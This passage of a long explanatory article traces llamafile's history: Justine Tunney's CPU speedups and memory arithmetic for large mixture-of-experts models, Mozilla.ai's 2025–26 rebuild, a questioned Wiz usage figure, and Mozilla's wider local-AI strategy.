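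Tunney told the audience that a Threadripper could now perform "almost like a GPU" and that AVX-512 was available to consumers for the first time. The second claim was wrong, since AMD's ordinary Ryzen desktop chips had offered AVX-512 since 2022 and some Intel desktop chips had it earlier. The Threadripper she tested, the 96-core PRO 7995WX, launched at about $10,000, more than almost any consumer graphics card.

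### Why reading speed matters

Tunney wanted people to think of llamafile less as a chatbot than as "a word-crunching machine", and said she liked using it to summarise blog posts. She played a side-by-side recording of the old and new versions summarising an essay by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The new version had started its summary while the old one was still far behind. She gave no timings and didn't name the model or the computer.

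Suppose, using invented speeds, that a computer reads 20 tokens a second and writes 4. To summarise a 3,000-token essay in 200 tokens, it needs 150 seconds to read and 50 to write. If it reads five times faster but writes no faster, the whole job takes 80 seconds instead of 200. For a 40-token question with a 200-token answer, the same improvement only cuts the total from 52 seconds to 50.4. Tunney's work on prompt processing was therefore most useful for the kind of task she demonstrated, and made little difference to short chats.

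### Cheap memory and large models

Near the end, Tunney said that she cared about intelligence, not really about performance. Intelligence, in her view, required larger models, and she pointed out that "RAM is cheap with CPUs". Her workstation had 512 GB of RAM, which cost her about as much as a graphics card and let her run "all the frontier models coming out" if she was willing to wait a little longer. She was delighted that someone had run Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from the French company Mistral, on a $350 CPU.

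Mixtral is a good example of why this can work. It has 141 billion parameters (another word for weights), but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of them, about 39 billion, for each token. As an illustration, suppose each weight takes 4.5 bits:

- The whole model needs 141 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 79 GB of memory, because any part of it may be necessary for the next token.
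- Each new token requires the computer to read 39 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 22 GB.
- A desktop computer that can read 80 GB of memory a second can therefore write at most about 3.6 tokens a second.

That is slow but usable, and no consumer graphics card of the time could hold 79 GB. The $350 covered only the processor, not the memory or the rest of the computer.

CPUs are not as far behind GPUs at generating text as their computing power suggests. In a passage that Willison quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Apple's M2 laptop chip with the A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The A100 has about 200 times the computing power but only about 20 times the memory bandwidth, so Karpathy expected the M2 to be about 20 times slower at this. Processing a long prompt depends much more on computing power. Mixture-of-experts models also needed their own kernels for this stage. Tunney, posting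 on GitHub as jart (2024), reported that these kernels made Mixtral 8x22B process prompts 60% faster on her Threadripper.

A month after the talk, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, judged it competitive with GPT-4o, then one of the best closed models. At 4.5 bits per weight it takes about 228 GB, so it would have fitted easily in Tunney's workstation. But it uses all its weights for every token, so even with four times the memory bandwidth of the desktop in the Mixtral example, it could generate only about 1.4 tokens a second. Tunney was right that she could run such a model, but at that speed the wait would be more than "a little longer".

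Her claim that this had gone "from impossible to possible for most consumers" was too strong even in 2024. Ordinary desktop computers can't take 512 GB of memory, and few people own a workstation that can. The price comparison is also out of date, because memory became much more expensive from late 2025 as manufacturers shifted production towards AI data centres.

Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion parameters and would need about 560 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, more memory than Tunney's workstation had. Willison's *28 posts tagged “llama-cpp”* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 807 GB as published, but it would shrink to about 223 GB at 4.5 bits. It uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so a computer with enough memory and a bandwidth of 80 GB a second could write up to about eight tokens a second, more than twice as many as with Mixtral. For people with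 the memory, the trend towards mixture-of-experts models has made Tunney's approach more practical.

But Alibaba says its later Qwen3.6-27B beats the much larger model on all major coding tests, and Willison ran a compressed version that takes up only 16.8 GB. Many home computers have enough memory for a model that size, so someone who wants programming help may gain more from a newer small model than from several hundred gigabytes of memory.

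Tunney ended by telling the audience that "individuals are making a big difference" and that they could too. Hood then invited them to apply to Mozilla's accelerator and announced Mozilla's support for sqlite-vec. Tunney's work is good evidence for her point, since one programmer's kernels made llama.cpp faster for everyone who used it. But Mozilla had paid for that work, and the large models she ran came from companies that could afford to train them.

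## What happened to llamafile after Tunney stepped back

Tunney kept releasing new versions quickly after the World's Fair talk. Hood reviewed them in Mozilla's *Llamafile v0.8.14* in October 2024. By then, llamafile opened a new chat interface in the terminal by default, instead of the web page it had inherited from llama.cpp. Whisperfile, which a volunteer known as cjpais helped create, let users run OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper from a single file, as llamafile does with language models, so they could transcribe recordings without uploading them.

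The most ambitious of these projects was Llamafiler, a new server that other programs could call the same way as OpenAI's. Tunney had finished the part that produces embeddings, the vectors that tools such as sqlite-vec search. Mozilla said this part ran three times as fast as llama.cpp's. She was still writing the part that generates text, and Mozilla planned to make Llamafiler the default server once that was ready.

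Prompt processing had also become faster, with help from Kawrakow. Mozilla reported that over a few months speeds had risen from 300 to 2,400 tokens a second on a Threadripper and from 8 to 80 on a Raspberry Pi 5.

### Depending on one developer

At FOSDEM in February 2025, Hood said Tunney had worked on llamafile full time for a year and had switched to part time. Mozilla was moving away from the "BDFL model". BDFL, or "benevolent dictator for life", is programmers' half-joking name for a founder who has the last word on everything. Hood invited C and C++ programmers to get in touch and said Llamafiler was still in progress.

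Tunney was about to join Google or had already joined. In *Social Animus* (2026), an essay on her website, she says she started the job at the beginning of Donald Trump's second term and describes it as making Gemini models run faster on Google's AI chips. She confirmed the move in an online comment in October 2025, joking that Google had liked llamafile so much that it wanted help with its language model too. By May 2026, when she published the essay, she had left Google and was tinkering with Cosmopolitan again.

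Having one expert in charge had let llamafile adopt changes quickly. Tunney writes that she watched the changes people proposed for llama.cpp and merged some of them into llamafile before Gerganov could. She says this let llamafile support Google's Gemma 2 before any other grassroots project did.

Llamafile was hard to keep up to date because it contained its own edited copy of llama.cpp. When a company released a model with a new internal design, llama.cpp's developers usually wrote the code to run it, but someone else then had to add that code to llamafile's copy and make it work with Tunney's kernels and with Cosmopolitan. Few programmers know all three codebases. According to Mozilla's release notes for version 0.9.3, from 2025, cjpais wrote three of its six changes, including support for two new model families, and Tunney wrote none. The next numbered version did not appear until March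 2026.

People who already had llamafiles lost very little. Each file contains everything it needs, so a copy from 2024 still runs whether or not anyone maintains the project. Tunney writes that no mistake by her successors could stop people from using the software. She is right about the old files, but they keep their bugs and can't run most newer kinds of model.

Llamafile also still depends on Tunney through Cosmopolitan, her own project. She accepts no anonymous contributions to Cosmopolitan and requires contributors to assign their copyright to her. Its open-source licence would let others continue it without her, though they would first have to understand its code.

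### Mozilla.ai's rebuild

Mozilla.ai, a company Mozilla founded in 2023, took over the code in October 2025. It said in *llamafile Returns* that it did so because it had already used llamafile in its own work, including experiments in which local models graded other models' answers, and because it thought the software suited its aim of giving people AI they could control. But the code needed refactoring and had to catch up with newer features of llama.cpp. Mozilla.ai also asked users why they had chosen llamafile and, "perhaps more tellingly", why they had moved to another tool, evidently suspecting that many had.

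The new team started again from llama.cpp itself rather than repairing the edited copy. It compiled llama.cpp with Cosmopolitan and then added llamafile's own features back, as it explained in *llamafile Reloaded*, the March 2026 announcement of version 0.10.0. Llama.cpp is now a separate component that the team can swap for a newer version.

Llamafile could therefore run recent models again, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It gained tool calling, which lets a model trigger a search or other action. It also gained support for the interface that Anthropic's models use, so a programmer could run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a local model. The rebuilt version kept Whisperfile.

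Other features did not, at least at first. Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* listed what was missing:

- The code for generating images was in the repository, but the team had not adapted it to the new version.
- The sandbox was gone. It limits what a running program may do, so that an attacker who finds a flaw can do less damage.
- Llama.cpp's embeddings feature had replaced Llamafiler's, the one Mozilla had promoted as three times faster.
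- Some command-line options no longer worked.

Tunney also reports a more serious loss. She writes that the rebuild made mixture-of-experts models 15 times slower, and that the new team wrote "a great report" about this. Mozilla.ai's announcement of 0.10.0 lists CPU optimisations among the features but gives no such figure, so the number rests on her account. She doesn't say which model or computer it applies to, or whether it measures the speed of reading prompts or writing answers.

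A large slowdown is plausible, though. In *llamafile : improve moe prompt eval speed on cpu* (2024), Tunney offered llama.cpp her kernels for mixture-of-experts models and reported that they doubled the speed at which her Threadripper processed prompts with Mixtral 8x7B. By her account, Gerganov stopped merging her changes, and Kawrakow's contributions had stayed in llamafile because of their licence. A program rebuilt from llama.cpp would have started without her unmerged changes or Kawrakow's contributions.

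The team has since restored some of what it lost. Local Model Watch's *llamafile v0.10.7公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release notes, lists six releases dated between 30 May and 5 December 2026. The last, version 0.10.7, corrects a calculation on ARM chips in code labelled "iqk", the prefix Kawrakow used for his kernels, so at least part of his work seems to be back. Another fix concerns the order in which the server opens its connection and enters the sandbox, so the sandbox is back too. Version 0.10.7 also fixes a memory error that a tall, narrow image could trigger in the chat, and adds Agentfile, a tool at a very early stage of development.

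Keeping up with llama.cpp is still most of the work. In *llamafile v0.10.5*, from August, Mozilla.ai called this "the real bottleneck" and reported updating its copy three times in two weeks, with an AI agent drafting the changes. The updates added support for models including Laguna-S-2.1, a coding model from Poolside that has 118 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would need about 66 GB of memory, and a computer that reads memory at 80 GB a second could generate at most about 18 tokens a second. Mozilla.ai described it as fast enough to use interactively, so any remaining slowdown no longer made such models impractical.

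### A community that was hard to see

In *Social Animus*, Tunney also explains how the Mozilla years ended. She writes that Mozilla sponsored her in order to support a community, but "as far as anyone could tell, there wasn't one". Llamafiles had hundreds of thousands of downloads on Hugging Face, but so few people used the project's issue tracker, where users report faults, that Mozilla could hardly believe the download count. After she became interested in Google's chips, all three people she had worked with at Mozilla moved on to other things "because we thought the llamafile project failed".

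Mozilla's April 2024 update, by contrast, had described "a growing community on our Discord server" and a number of contributors. Six months later, Mozilla named four volunteers who regularly improved the software. Both accounts can be largely true. Mozilla was describing a chat server in the project's first months, in a post meant to attract more people, while Tunney was looking back at an issue tracker after the project had lost momentum. "There wasn't one" is too strong a claim about contributors, since Kawrakow and cjpais did substantial work, but it is more believable about ordinary users.

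Tunney thinks the tracker was quiet because her code had few bugs. In an earlier job writing software for machines that take back empty bottles, she had learned that customers call only when something breaks. That may be part of the reason, but people who try a program once and forget about it don't report bugs either, and download counts include them. Mozilla.ai seems to have had such people in mind when it asked to hear from anyone who had "tried it once and moved on".

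### Did a third of organisations use it?

Tunney, however, has since written in an essay that *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025*, a report by the security company Wiz, showed a third of organisations using llamafile, more than used Ollama, llama.cpp or Anthropic's developer kit. The essay ends with an appeal for donations. She says her only income at the time was $15,000 a year, which she received for being among the top 300 GitHub users, and argues that funders should look at whose software organisations really use.

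Llamafile does not appear in Wiz's *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025* (2025), the company's public summary of its report. The summary draws on hundreds of thousands of public cloud accounts and counts software kits as well as models. It reports OpenAI's kits in 67% of cloud environments, while Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025) gives 63%. Neither explains how Wiz decided that an organisation was "using" a program.

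The next edition, Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), is clearer about its method. Researchers inventoried AI-related resources and counted "infrastructure and configuration signals". This method can find installed software without showing that anyone runs it. Wiz also found that 68% of organisations hosting their own models got at least some of them bundled inside other companies' software, and that some of these organisations might not realise they had them.

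Wiz probably changed its method somewhat between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition put the share of organisations hosting their own models at 75%, while the 2026 edition put it at 63% or more and described such hosting as still growing. But both editions rely on data from customers' cloud accounts, and the earlier one probably didn't measure how often people ran each program.

Llamafile may also appear in so many organisations because other software contains its name. LangChain includes code for connecting to llamafile, and llama.cpp includes Tunney's kernels in a folder called "llamafile". A scanner that searches for names might therefore find "llamafile" on a server where nobody has ever run it. Wiz has not confirmed this, so it is only a guess, but it would explain how a program with so little activity on its issue tracker could outrank Ollama.

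Wiz's data cover rented cloud servers, not the personal computers on which Mozilla had wanted llamafile to run, so even a perfectly accurate count would provide little information about local AI.

### Competing with llama.cpp and Ollama

In 2023 llamafile spared users an afternoon of installing tools. Now anyone can install llama.cpp with one command from its website, or through the common package managers for Mac and Windows, and start a server with another command. Llama.cpp has about 123,500 stars on GitHub, and Hugging Face has acquired its team. Version 1.0.0 came out in November 2026 (Bevenius, 2026, *llama.cpp v1.0.0*). Ollama raised $65 million in July 2026 and reportedly had nearly nine million users.

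Llamafile no longer has a clear speed advantage to offset this. Before the rebuild, it could beat llama.cpp on a CPU because it had kernels that llama.cpp lacked. Now it takes most of its inference code from llama.cpp and supports new models later than llama.cpp does. Mozilla.ai accepts this, and in August described llamafile as a project whose "whole value is packaging".

Brethof AI's *llamafile (web chat) review*, from November 2026, found problems even with the packaging. On a Linux computer with an Nvidia card, llamafile wrote more than 40 tokens a second, but it couldn't use the card until the reviewers installed a C compiler that none of the installation guides mentioned. They concluded that llamafile "adds nothing over llama.cpp itself". This was one small site's test on one machine, and the reviewers loaded the model from a separate file, so they didn't test llamafile's distinctive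 feature, which is combining the model and the software in one file. Still, many people use llamafile with a separate model file, and on Windows they often have to. One of the models Mozilla.ai promoted in August fits 27 billion parameters into about 6 GB by allowing each weight only three values, and even that exceeds Windows's size limit for executable files.

Llamafile's remaining advantage is the single file, which is easy to share or keep. Researchers who want to rerun an old experiment with exactly the same software have a good reason to keep one. Most other people who run local models are now better off with Ollama or llama.cpp.

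### Local AI in Mozilla's plans for 2026

It is unclear whether Mozilla Builders still runs. Hood's 2025 theme, "the next user agent", is the last one Mozilla is known to have announced, and llamafile's documentation now mentions the program mainly to explain where the project came from. Most of Mozilla.ai's website is about two newer products, Otari, which manages a company's use of models from different providers, and Octonous, an agent that does office tasks. The site also includes llamafile in its list of open tools.

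Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, described the wider strategy in an interview with Turing Post early in 2026. Krikorian wants Mozilla to do for AI what it did for the web, but said nobody could "with an honest face" tell small firms still working out what to build to start with open-source AI. OpenAI's interface was "kind of lovely", Krikorian said, because one call hid all the complexity, while open-source developers had to piece together many separate tools. Krikorian still uses OpenAI's interface to form ideas and build quick prototypes, and said Mozilla's own AI team relied heavily on closed tools.

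Hood had made nearly the same complaint a year earlier, using the image of the bullet train and the traffic jam. Llamafile had removed the obstacle of getting a model to run at all, but a developer building a product also has to test the model's answers, trace its errors and connect it to data, and a single file doesn't help much with those tasks.

Krikorian thought the balance changed once a company knew what it wanted. Pinterest had reported saving $10 million by moving to open models, and he expected more such stories in 2026. Mozilla's part would be to make switching easy. Its any-llm tool gives programmers one interface to many models, open or closed, local or remote, so they can change supplier without rewriting their software. Krikorian expected Mozilla to work on developer tools and perhaps data, and to leave the models and the computing power to others.

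Local AI was the theme of the Builders program in 2024, but it is a smaller part of this plan. Krikorian recommended it where it has a practical advantage. A browser that completes a user's sentences should not have to contact a server at every keystroke, and an app for places with poor connections, such as those Krikorian works with in Africa, may have to run on the device. For most other purposes, Mozilla now treats a local model as one of several options people should be free to choose.
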